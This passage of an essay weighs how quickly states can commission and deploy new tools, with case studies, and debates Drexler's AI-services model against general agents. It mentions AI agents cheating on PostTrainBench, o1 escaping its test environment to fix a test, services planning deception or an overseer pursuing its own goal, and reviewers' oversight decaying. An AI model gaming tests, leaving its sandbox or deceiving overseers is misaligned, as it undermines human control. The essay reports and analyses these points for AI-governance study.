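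Sometimes the builder needs more information rather than a better score. Researchers used ERA to work out how the brain cells in a simulated zebrafish influence one another. Its first programs predicted the activity well by using statistical shortcuts. When the researchers gave it a diagram of how the cells were connected, it found the actual mechanism. They could tell the difference because the fish was simulated and they knew the right answer, which a government studying a real problem usually wouldn't know.

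### Back to the power lines

In the power-line example, until somebody suspects a microbe, the state has no photographs labelled "infected" and no way to score a program that looks for infection.

It could still request a different tool. The fault log shows which lines failed and when, so it could provide the data and the score for a program that predicts tomorrow's failures. ERA could probably build a good one within a day or two, and the program might well learn that lines with the new insulation fail on damp nights. That would be a strong clue, but the program would score just as well if the cause were a chemical reaction or a badly made joint, so the score wouldn't lead the search towards a microbe. Somebody would have to look at the program, wonder why dampness mattered only for the new material, and send a person up a pole to check.

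After the diagnosis, the state can define the score for its detector. Accuracy is an obvious choice but a bad one. Suppose the state has 1,000 photographs of cable and 50 of them show damage. A program that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time. Another program finds 45 of the 50 damaged cables but raises 95 false alarms, so it's right only 90% of the time. A search for the highest accuracy would choose the first program, which is useless because it never finds damage. If the state instead gives one penalty point for a false alarm and 20 for a missed damaged cable, the first program gets 1,000 points and the second gets 195.

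The photographs could also mislead the search. Crews go out on wet days because that is when the lines fail. If they photograph damaged cables in the rain and healthy ones in sunshine, the search may produce a tool that detects rain instead of damage. Held-out photographs from the same days wouldn't reveal this, because the damaged cables in them would also be the wet ones. The state should instead hold out whole districts, and make sure that those photographs include healthy cables in the rain and damaged ones in the sun.

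Collecting the photographs would take most of the time. If crews can photograph and swab 50 stretches of cable a day, 1,000 labelled photographs take 20 working days. The search might need little more than a day if it went like ERA's satellite search, which made most of its progress in the first 100 candidates. Doubling the number of crews would save the state two weeks, while an AI that searched ten times faster would save about one day out of a month.

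A coating that resists the microbe would take longer, because a computer can't score the candidates. Chemists have to test each one in a dish with the microbe. If a test lasts two weeks and the laboratory has room for 30 at a time, 300 candidates take 20 weeks. The state's materials system could help shorten the list, but it was trained only on sterile samples, so the chemists couldn't trust it to choose the best coating.

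## How long does a state take to put a new tool into use?

A newly discovered coating that stops the microbe wouldn't protect any power lines until a factory had made tonnes of it, a regulator had allowed crews to spray it near farms and rivers, and the crews had learned how. An AI that builds tools in hours speeds up only one step in putting a tool into use, and the other steps often take longer.

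### Seven steps and a hundred days

Suppose a state takes 100 days to get a new tool into use, divided like this:

| Step | What has to happen | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody realises there is a problem that no tool covers | 20 |
| Specifying | Officials decide what kind of tool they need | 15 |
| Building | Engineers or an AI make a version that works | 10 |
| Testing | Users find out how well it works and what harm it does | 20 |
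| Approving | Somebody with authority allows it and pays for it | 15 |
| Producing | Factories make enough copies and deliver them | 12 |
| Training users | People learn to use it and when not to trust it | 8 |

The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any such list. If AI makes building 100 times faster, that step takes 0.1 days and the total falls only to 90.1 days. With six uncovered problems a year, the state would have 541 problem-days instead of 600. In general, if building takes *b* of *T* days and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is

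*T* − *b* + *b*/*s*

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar point in 1967 about computers with many processors. However large *s* gets, the state can't save more than *b* days. Cutting each of the other six steps by an eighth would save 11 days, slightly more than building the tool instantly would.

The state can also let steps overlap. If factories start production and users start training during testing and approval, the process in the example takes 20 fewer days. But if the tool then fails its tests, the state will have paid for thousands of useless copies.

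Software avoids most of the production step because copying a program costs almost nothing. A health ministry could send a new forecasting program to every hospital in an afternoon. Somebody would still have to test it on live data, allow it onto hospital computers and teach staff what the forecasts mean. So when ERA writes a program within a day, or an agent trains a small model in the ten hours PostTrainBench allows, these remaining steps may still take up most of the time before the tool is in use.

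### Armoured trucks for Iraq

US Marines in Iraq drove Humvees, whose flat bottoms take the full force of a bomb buried in the road. A mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast. On 17 February 2005, Marine commanders sent an urgent request for 1,169 of them. Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony to Congress from its audit office, gives most of the dates that followed:

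| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Officials stop processing the request | 6 |
| November 2006 | First contract, with orders for 144 vehicles | 21 |
| February 2007 | First ten vehicles produced | 24 |
| October 2007 | Initial operational capability | 32 |
| March 2008 | 6,935 vehicles produced | 37 |
| July 2009 | 16,204 produced, 13,848 of them in the field | 53 |

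The longest wait was for a decision. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) found that the department had known about both the threat and MRAP vehicles before the Iraqi insurgency began in 2003. It also reported that riding in an MRAP instead of an armoured Humvee cut a Marine's risk of death or injury by a factor of four or five.

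In June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace all the Humvees in Iraq with a better-armoured model that was already in production. The officials handling the request for MRAPs took this as the answer and never put it before the council that could have ordered them. But the new Humvees didn't protect Marines well against bombs that exploded underneath, and insurgents were using more of these.

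The Arizona Daily Star reported that military officials later gave a different reason, that no company could have supplied such a fleet quickly. The production record partly supports this, since manufacturers didn't build more than 1,000 MRAPs in a month until December 2007. But they reached that rate 13 months after the first contract, and an order in 2005 could have let them start increasing production much earlier.

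Once the Pentagon had decided, it moved fast. It used only proven technology, kept its requirements to a minimum and signed contracts with nine suppliers, two of which it later dropped. It gave MRAPs priority for scarce materials, and some companies bought steel before they had orders. The Pentagon also ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began, so it later had to fix problems with reliability, mobility and safety through repairs and design changes. Sullivan doubts that other programmes could get the same top priority or emergency funding, but thinks they could copy the simple requirements and the competition.

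AI that designs vehicles would have saved almost no time here. AI might have helped more by comparing casualties in different vehicles and showing officials that the Humvees weren't solving the problem. A simple reminder program could have flagged an urgent request that had gone six months without a decision, though somebody would still have had to act on it.

### A vaccine designed in 36 hours

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. The first volunteer received the vaccine 65 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. A trial of about 30,000 people began on day 198, and US regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, day 342.

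So trials and review took 277 of the 342 days, or about four fifths. If an AI had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have had it a day and a half sooner.

Much of the wait in the large trial was for volunteers to catch COVID-19 in their daily lives. By the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo half had fallen ill, compared with 11 in the vaccinated half. The difference is convincing, but researchers couldn't see it until enough people had been infected. Recruiting twice as many volunteers would have roughly halved this part of the wait, if the clinics could have enrolled them all in the same time. AI might help by predicting where infections were about to rise, so that researchers could recruit there.

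In June 2021 the G7 backed the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of a pandemic threat. In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). CEPI was more hopeful the next month, when its strategy (2026) described the mission as achievable in the "not-too-distant future".

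A real test came that spring, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 17 May over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A hundred days later, two vaccines designed for it were in Phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly check safety. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the first entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, day 197. By then the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, and there was still no approved vaccine.

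Some steps went very well. CEPI estimates that the WHO received a report less than two weeks after the first case, compared with a month for COVID-19 and three months for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. The Serum Institute of India made doses for trials within two weeks of getting the materials, and has since made about 620,000 doses without knowing whether the vaccine works. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine* that the vaccine alliance Gavi has provisionally secured up to 1.5 million doses of a candidate vaccine. If the trial succeeds, health workers won't have to wait for production to start.

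The response also used an existing vaccine. Ervebo, which is licensed against the better-known Ebola virus, entered the same efficacy trial in October, more than a month before the purpose-built vaccine. Nobody yet knows whether Ervebo protects people against Bundibugyo, but an existing tool with a good safety record can reach a trial sooner.

Paperwork caused some of the delay. Laboratories had blood samples from survivors of related diseases but struggled to move them across borders because they lacked the right agreements. On 19 November, six months into the emergency, CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) still called on officials to settle the order of regulatory approvals and keep liability disputes from delaying the vaccines. AI can draft such agreements in minutes, but ministries and companies still have to accept them.

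### Drones that nobody can jam

Both sides in Ukraine use small drones whose pilots steer by watching live video from an onboard camera. Ordinary ones depend on a radio link, so defenders jam them by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. A fibre-optic drone trails a glass cable, thinner than a fishing line, that carries the video and the commands. It uses no radio signals, so a jammer has no effect on it, and updating the jammer's software would not help.

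Accounts differ on when Russia first used fiber-optic drones. The Association of Old Crows, a society for electronic warfare specialists, puts it in spring 2024, while NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Frontline Innovation* (2025) puts the first documented use in late 2024. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates the first large-scale use to August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Russian drones attacked vehicles on the single road that supplied those troops, who withdrew in March 2025.

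Ukraine had seen the idea first. *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) reports that Ukrainian developers showed fibre-optic flights to the military in 2022, but nobody was interested. The price was a sensible reason to refuse, since ten kilometres of cable cost about $3,000, nearly ten times as much as a standard drone. But as jamming improved, cheap drones became worse value because more of them failed to reach their targets. Officials knew about the technology but were slow to notice that conditions had changed in its favour.

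According to Ukrainska Pravda's *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025), everyone was sure in early 2024 that engineers would choose machine vision, in which the drone recognises its target and steers itself. But machine vision needed a trained neural network and many months of testing, and it still hadn't fully proved itself by January 2025, while a reel of cable was ready sooner. A state that can build AI tools very quickly might make the same mistake more often, because it will be tempted to specify an AI tool for every problem.

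Ukraine's production of fibre-optic drones had surged by mid-2025, roughly a year after Russian ones appeared in large numbers, and its military approved more than 80 designs within months. In *20% to 70%*, Vivdych (2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

Copying the weapon didn't stop Russia from using it, and defending against it has taken longer than copying it. NATO held a contest for ideas in June 2025, ten months after the Kursk attacks began, and received 162 proposals, including cheap radars, AI-aimed gun turrets and a five-barrelled shotgun. Several finalists said they could field prototypes within six months. Ukraine's most widespread defence is netting hung over roads, which is much simpler. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road* (2026),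 one government service covered 1,066 kilometres between January and July 2026. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* sets out plans for 4,000 kilometres by the end of the year.

Ukraine also uses a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables (Chapple, *'Smart Barbed Wire'*). In November 2026, 27 months after Kursk, ten boxes that fire nets at approaching drones were in combat trials (Vivdych, 2026, *Fishing for drones*). So Ukraine had a copy of the weapon within about a year and large-scale physical protection within about two, but Sutea still sees no single defence that solves the problem.

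For the copy, the longest step was recognising its value, which took about two years from the first demonstration. For the defence, the longest steps have been finding something that works and then making enough of it. AI can shorten parts of this process. With enough recordings, engineers could quickly train a program to recognise an approaching drone by its sound or shape. But the program must be paired with a gun or a net, and people still have to put up thousands of kilometres of poles.

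### The Pentagon's rules for fast software

The US defence department, now officially the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy on 9 January that goes after several of these delays. Most of it concerns software:

- AI companies must make it possible to deploy their latest models across the department within 30 days of public release, and this is a main condition for future purchases.
- An office that refuses a request for data from the department's AI chief has to justify the refusal within seven days.
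- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
- Seven projects had to give a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years".

The last goal sounds unrealistic for anything physical. A programmer might change how a drone responds to a new kind of jamming within hours of learning about it, but MRAP factories took ten months to go from ten vehicles a month to more than a thousand, even with top priority and plenty of money.

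The rule on data could matter more than the rule on models, because an AI can't build a tool to recognise damage in photographs if another office won't release them, and most disputes between ministries last longer than seven days.

Waiving requirements is riskier. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth counts testing rules among the barriers to speed. The strategy also states that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. This may be right for a program that sorts supply requests, because people can spot its mistakes and switch it off, but it is much harder to defend for a tool that chooses targets. People find subtle errors like those in the Air Force's AI plans through testing.

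There is some evidence of progress. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the department announced agreements in May to use eight leading AI companies' systems on its classified networks. That is quick for such sensitive networks, but an agreement doesn't show that anybody got a useful tool sooner. The strategy requires officials to measure how long each project takes to deploy something, but those figures go to the deputy secretary every month, so outsiders have little to judge the strategy by. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) points out that this is the department's third AI strategy in four years, which suggests that removing barriers is harder than ordering people to remove them.

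### Preparing without knowing what for

Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and military historian, argued in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies rely too much on predicting an enemy's next weapon. Some surprises will always happen, so an army should prepare to recover from them quickly. Finkel thinks this takes a doctrine that allows for several ways of fighting, varied equipment that troops can put to new uses, commanders who are used to thinking for themselves, and a way to spread lessons fast.

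One of Finkel's cases closely resembles that of the fibre-optic drones. In the 1973 war, Egyptian soldiers attacked Israeli tanks with Sagger missiles, which they steered through a thin wire. Within days, without waiting for new equipment, tank crews were learning to watch for the launch, fire towards the person steering and keep moving. German troops in 1941 also used what they already had. Their usual anti-tank guns could hardly damage the Soviet T-34 tank, so they turned heavy anti-aircraft guns on it.

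Finkel's argument has limits. The Israeli and German armies lost many people before they adapted, and an army that had predicted the weapon might have avoided some of those losses. Varied equipment and spare capacity also cost money every year, whether or not a surprise comes. Flexibility in the field wouldn't have been enough for the Marines, who asked for the right vehicle but then depended on an office in the United States.

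CEPI's approach to vaccines combines prediction with flexibility by preparing for whole families of related viruses instead of trying to guess which virus will cause the next epidemic. More than a decade of work on other members of the Ebola family gave researchers a head start on Bundibugyo. Even so, they had almost no data on Bundibugyo itself, and most other families have had less investment.

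These cases suggest four things for a state to prepare, whatever the next problem is. The first is data and samples, with permission to share them. The Uganda Virus Research Institute already had survivor samples and laboratory methods when the Bundibugyo outbreak began, and a researcher there said that without them the team would have been "just observing". The power company in the earlier example could keep pieces of every cable it installs and photograph some of them each year, so that engineers would have undamaged cables to compare with the damaged ones.

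The state also needs places to test things. CEPI had arranged networks of laboratories, trial experts and manufacturers in advance, and it activated six of them within three days of the declaration. A power company could set aside a few kilometres of line where engineers are allowed to try coatings that might fail.

Spare production is the most expensive of the four. Suppose an idle coating factory costs $10 million a year and the state needs it once every five years, when it saves 60 days. The state then pays $50 million, or about $830,000 for each day saved. This is cheap in an epidemic but probably wasteful for a minor fault in rural power lines. A contract that lets the state take over an ordinary paint factory in an emergency would cost much less, though the changeover would take time.

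Approval rules cost the least to prepare. Officials can decide in advance how much evidence they'll want in an emergency. They could allow crews to coat 1% of the lines after two weeks of good results, 10% after a month and the rest after three months. They could also approve a method once and ask for less evidence about each new version. Moderna's vaccine for the omicron variant of COVID-19 went from strain change to approval in nine weeks, partly because regulators already had so much data on the original. A state could treat a trusted way of building forecasting programs similarly, as long as somebody still tested each program on new cases. Those tests matter because a new version can have flaws that aren't obvious, as with KataGo, where each patched version of the program looked fixed until researchers attacked it again.

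### What a general agent would have to wait for

In the 100-day example, suppose a rival's general agent takes one day to notice the problem, one day to specify a tool and 0.1 days to build it. Testing, approval, production and training still take 55 days, so the rival waits 57.1 days. A state that has only made building faster waits 90.1 days. The rival's 33-day lead comes entirely from the steps before building, where the agent's breadth helps it work out what is wrong and what to do about it.

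That lead would have made little difference in two of the historical cases. An agent could have recommended MRAPs on the first day, but the Marine commanders did that anyway. It would still have had to wait for the trial of 30,000 volunteers to show whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. In Ukraine, though, an agent might have predicted in 2022 or 2023 that better jamming would make expensive cable worth buying, which could have saved more than a year if officials had believed it.

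The agent has a bigger advantage when the answer is only information. A ministry that already uses an agent has installed it, approved it and trained its staff. The agent can therefore start on an unfamiliar problem the same morning, while a state with narrow tools has to go through every step for a new program. A careful ministry would still test the agent on the new kind of task before trusting it, but many would skip this under pressure.

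A general agent could also shorten physical testing by choosing better candidates. In the power-line example, the chemists need 20 weeks to test 300 coatings. If an agent could cut the list to the 60 most promising, they would need only four weeks. A narrow materials tool could do the same once somebody had retrained it on data from cable with the microbe growing on it. The chemists' first batches of tests would supply some of that data.

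## Is a service that can build any tool already a general agent?

In the 100-day example, the rival's 33-day lead came from noticing the problem and specifying a tool sooner. A state could close most of that gap by automating those two steps as well as building the tool. It would then have a *tool-building service*, an AI system or group of systems that produces new tools on request. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that services like this can do everything a general agent can, and more safely. Several critics think a service able to build any tool would already be general AI.

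### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. One computer system can build another without changing itself, so a state that can build a system for any task doesn't need a single system that does them all. It's natural to picture general AI as a single system that keeps learning, because people learn a job and do it with the same brain.

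LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's 2019 report treats building a new service as another such task. This task divides into smaller ones, such as interpreting the request, suggesting designs, testing the product and monitoring it in use, and different AI systems can do them.

In his January 2019 summary of the report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains that when a new task comes up, the service that creates services trains a new system for it or combines existing ones. The whole collection can therefore do any task, although no single service can. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services".

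An individual service may still know a great deal, even if it does only one task. Drexler's example is translation, which only turns one text into another. A system that translates chemistry papers needs to know some chemistry, and one that translates everything would benefit from knowing about history, psychology and engineering too.

### Why this might be safer

Many fears about AI agents assume the agent has an open-ended goal. A system that tries to maximise something indefinitely has a use for more money and computers, and for protection against shutdown. But a service that must deliver one design by Friday, within a budget, gains little from them. Drexler adds that training such a service harder usually makes it use fewer resources.

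The experiments on tool building support only part of this. The agents in PostTrainBench also worked within tight limits, and some still cheated. The limits kept the damage small, but they didn't make the agents do what their users wanted.

Drexler also wants the services to be separate, with some proposing designs and others competing to find faults in them. People can control what information each service receives. Secret cooperation between them should be difficult if they have different knowledge and the critics don't remember earlier dealings.

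People would also choose the goals. A self-driving car has to brake without waiting for human approval, but Drexler argues that quality matters more than speed in most strategic decisions. A system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options and leave the choice to people, and senior officials will probably want to keep their authority anyway.

The report warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and give bad actors more power. In the comments on Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked what would stop somebody from building an agent out of services as soon as they could. Shah replied that Drexler wouldn't expect the agent to be much more capable than the services, though Shah himself disagreed with that view.

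Dai also asked about a service that writes plans, such as a plan to cure cancer. A deadline for writing the plan doesn't limit what the plan does, and the plan could include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah thought such dangers would be easier to deal with in a plan than in the system that wrote it, but couldn't really say why. In Drexler's report, many systems would do separate parts of medical research, with people overseeing them. That is a good answer for cancer, where researchers already know many of the parts. It helps less with an unforeseen problem, because people can't divide up a problem they don't yet understand.

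### What Drexler has written since

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, published in July 2023, Drexler acknowledged that a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened the 2019 report's argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. Drexler also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than the report had assumed, and that somebody would probably develop them. But Drexler argued that "Generality facilitates specialization", because developers can easily adapt a general model to a particular job.

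Drexler develops this idea in *AI Prospects*, an essay series he began in 2024. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) points out that the computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size. The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could instead train 100 models a tenth of the size, or 10,000 models a hundredth of the size. Drexler expects large general models to become coordinators that hand work to small specialists. An early example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model can call on 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

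Drexler's essay suggests that AI systems could eventually identify which specialists are missing, create training data, train them and connect them to the rest. This could cut development from months to hours when there are good measures of performance and the risks are low. A state with narrow tools would need a very similar service. The essay also describes a new risk: a coordinating model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources.

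*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) describes how people might use such systems on large projects. Several general models compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from AI systems that point out problems. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and authority, while others monitor the results. Drexler concludes that safety comes from this structure, so people don't have to choose between limiting AI's capability and trusting it to behave well.

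Even if that is right, it doesn't help a state that allows only narrow tools. Drexler wants to use general AI and organise it safely, and the models that propose plans in his design are as general as anything a rival would have.

### Could the services keep up?

Gwern argues that users of agents will beat users of tools because people are slow. If a person's check takes half the time of each trading decision, Amdahl's law implies that a faster algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole decision. The person may also stop being useful. In chess contests where people teamed up with computers, people once won games by choosing well among the moves their programs suggested. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided the games.

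Trading and chess are favourable examples for this argument, because a trader can lose money in microseconds and a chess program can check its moves better than any person can. When a project has to wait weeks for laboratory tests, a one-day review by officials adds little delay. The chess example is more worrying for the longer term, because a review is useless if the reviewers have become much less capable than the system they review.

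Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. An experimenter who uses early results to decide what to measure next can do at least 50% better than one who divides the effort evenly. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always choose not to act, so at worst it equals a tool, and it does better whenever acting helps.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, but data on an unforeseen problem is usually scarce. The state can also get much of the benefit of choosing experiments without giving a system control over anything. In the power-line example, a program could use the results from each batch of coatings to suggest the next batch to the chemists.

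Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that people can always divide work among services. While writing the post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another service that writes the post. The system could learn its own way of dividing the work, but then people might not understand what each part does, and Drexler's plan depends on each service having a known task.

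Ngo also says that the overseer, the service that combines the others, would need a broad understanding of the world to use them well on new tasks, and might have to run for a long time to carry out complex plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use every other service to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether divided systems can compete.

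Shah thinks services will arrive first because they need less computation, but expects a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody can build one. In image recognition and language, systems that learned a whole task from start to finish overtook systems that engineers had assembled from parts.

Results since then are mixed. As Ngo and Shah would expect, OpenAI's general model o3 outperformed an earlier specialist, and the Tufa team's model did better without hand-made tools. But agents were much better at recognising impossible tasks when the work was split between a planner and an executor, so dividing the work can help, at least when the parts are general models.

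### Where the generality went

Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, thinks Drexler failed to foresee in his 2019 report how developers would build specialised AI. The report gave readers the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task. It came out just before GPT-2. Developers now train one foundation model at great expense and adapt it cheaply to many tasks.

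Barnett illustrates the difference with invented prices. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, 100 tasks cost $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost about $1.1 trillion.

This helps fast commissioning, because a state that already has the general model can add tools for very little money. But it also means that the generality is in the model, even if every finished product does only one job. ERA, which writes scientific software, looks like a narrow tool, but it runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that somebody could connect to a web browser instead, so a state that banned general models would lose ERA too.

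Services are also less independent when they are built on the same model. One commenter on Barnett's post argued that copies of GPT-4 have the same memories and mostly the same values, so they're closer to a single entity than to Drexler's competing services. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service that didn't plot or coordinate with its copies. For a state, this means that services built on one model may not conspire, but they may overlook the same things, much as different AI weather models tended to err on the same events. Drexler argues in a 2023 article that developers can make models differ through training and instructions. Using critics from another company would probably help more, although Barnett expects that only a few companies will be able to afford the best foundation models.

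### The dilemma

Ngo summed up the problem in 2019. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, and the weaker each one is, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a single agent. For a state that wants to keep to narrow tools, the argument can run like this:

1. A general agent's main advantage over a fixed portfolio is that it can deal with problems no existing tool covers.
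2. To match the agent's speed, a tool-building service must notice that the existing tools are failing, work out what is needed and build it.
3. It must be able to do this in any field, because nobody knows where the next problem will arise.
4. A system that can do all this in any field is not a narrow tool.
5. If the state restricts the service to certain fields or certain steps, problems outside those limits will take longer to solve.
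6. Therefore, the state can't both match the agent's speed on every problem and keep to narrow tools.

### Does it hold?

The argument is valid, and its fourth premise follows almost directly from the definition of a narrow tool. But a system can fall outside that definition in two very different ways, by having broad knowledge or by having broad goals that it pursues over a long time. According to *Agenty AGI* (2022), Drexler's distinction between services and agents concerns only the goals. For example, a translator that knows everything but only translates is still a service.

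So the conclusion should worry a state less if it opposes general agents only because it fears losing control of them. Aguirre's proposal, for example, might allow a very knowledgeable builder that waits for instructions, because it would lack high autonomy.

The two properties may not stay separate, though. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them behave more like agents. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Companies are also making their models more independent because customers want that. Drexler's 2023 article acknowledges that language models can easily act out the worst kinds of agent. A state therefore can't assume that a builder has no goals beyond its task. It has to test for such goals and limit what the builder can access.

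The second premise is true only if the state insists on matching the agent's speed. People can notice problems and choose what to build themselves, as governments always have, and use AI only to build it. This takes longer, by an amount that depends on the problem. The dilemma is therefore a tradeoff between time and control, which a state can make differently for a slow crop disease than for a cyberattack.

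The state could also replace the single builder in the third premise with one for each large field. This works if the problem stays within one field, but the failing power lines involve electricity, materials and biology. The biology builder could make an excellent detector for the microbe, but somebody would first have to send it the problem.

Another commenter on Barnett's post asks who would do the "business development", meaning finding out which new services people need. If the AI does it, the economy moves towards central planning by a general AI. If the AI company does it, the company has to understand thousands of uses, and will be tempted to let its AI do most of the work. If every customer does it, many will try to make their models act on their own, as people were already doing with GPT-4. A government would face the same choice between its AI, a central agency and its individual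 ministries.

### Three ways to deal with the power lines

Suppose three states have the same unexplained short circuits in damp weather. Each needs a detector that recognises the damage in photographs, and each has a builder that can write one in a day. The states differ in how much they leave to AI.

In the first state, people specify every tool. The builder accepts only a task with data and a score, so it builds nothing until an official requests a tool. The first request may well be wrong. Because the lines fail on damp nights, the grid operator might order a better forecast of damp nights, but even an excellent forecast wouldn't stop the microbe from damaging the lines. Eventually somebody swabs a cable and finds the microbe, and the state orders the right tool.

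The second state lets a general model read its fault logs, weather data and purchasing records, but the model can only make proposals. It finds that only the new insulation fails, and lists a microbe, a chemical reaction and badly made joints as possible causes. It then suggests swabbing a few failed cables and opening their joints to find out which is right. Officials approve the inspection and, later, the detector.

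In the third state, the service acts alone. It sends out the crews, orders the laboratory tests, builds the detector and distributes it as soon as its own checks are complete. The made-up figures below count days from the first unusual failures:

| Step | People specify every tool | Model proposes, people approve | Service acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the pattern | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding the cause | 30 | 10 | 7 |
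| Photographing cable | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Building the detector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing and approving | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 133 | 55 | 45 |

Letting a model make proposals saves 78 days, and letting it act without approval saves only another 10, because the crews need four weeks to take the photographs either way.

The 60-day figure in the first column is the least certain. If a line worker mentions the slime in the first week, the first state finishes in 80 days and the second state's lead shrinks to 25 days. If nobody notices the slime for two years, the lead is more than 700 days.

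Waiting for approval would matter far more if the problem moved quickly. A cyberattack that spreads through the grid in ten minutes would be over long before an official read the proposal. The second state could prepare by approving certain actions in advance, such as disconnecting an infected substation for up to an hour, which the system could then take on its own.

Acting alone also has an advantage, because the third state could start warming its lines with extra current on the second evening, which would keep the insulation dry. But the cause is still a guess by then. If the real cause were badly made joints, the extra current could overheat them and start fires, and the service might have applied it to every rural line at once. An engineer asked to approve the plan would probably try it on a few lines first.

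A careful state could make the third design equally cautious. A commenter on Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* points out that people can limit a single agent's time and money too. The state might let its service spend up to $10,000 and change the current on up to 1% of the lines without asking. Each such limit makes the third design more like the second.

The second design can fail in a less visible way if officials stop reading the proposals. Suppose the model makes five a day and each takes two hours to check properly. The state could easily afford the 3,650 hours a year this requires, which is full-time work for about two people. But after a year of good proposals, they may start approving everything without checking. Gwern also cites a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback. The state could slip in fifty bad proposals a year to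 see how many its reviewers catch, and pay for another company's model to produce arguments against the real ones.

Some proposals will be to give the AI more authority. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the owner's most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan a tool can find may be to let the AI act. The model in the second state might correctly calculate that it would find faults sooner if it controlled the crews' schedule. It could propose this without any hidden motive, as an honest answer to how to repair the lines fastest.

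The second and third states could be running the same software and differ only in whether the model has the passwords for the grid and the crews' schedule. A minister could hand over those passwords in an afternoon during a bad storm. A foreign inspector would therefore have to look at a state's permissions and working habits, as well as its models, to know which design it was using.
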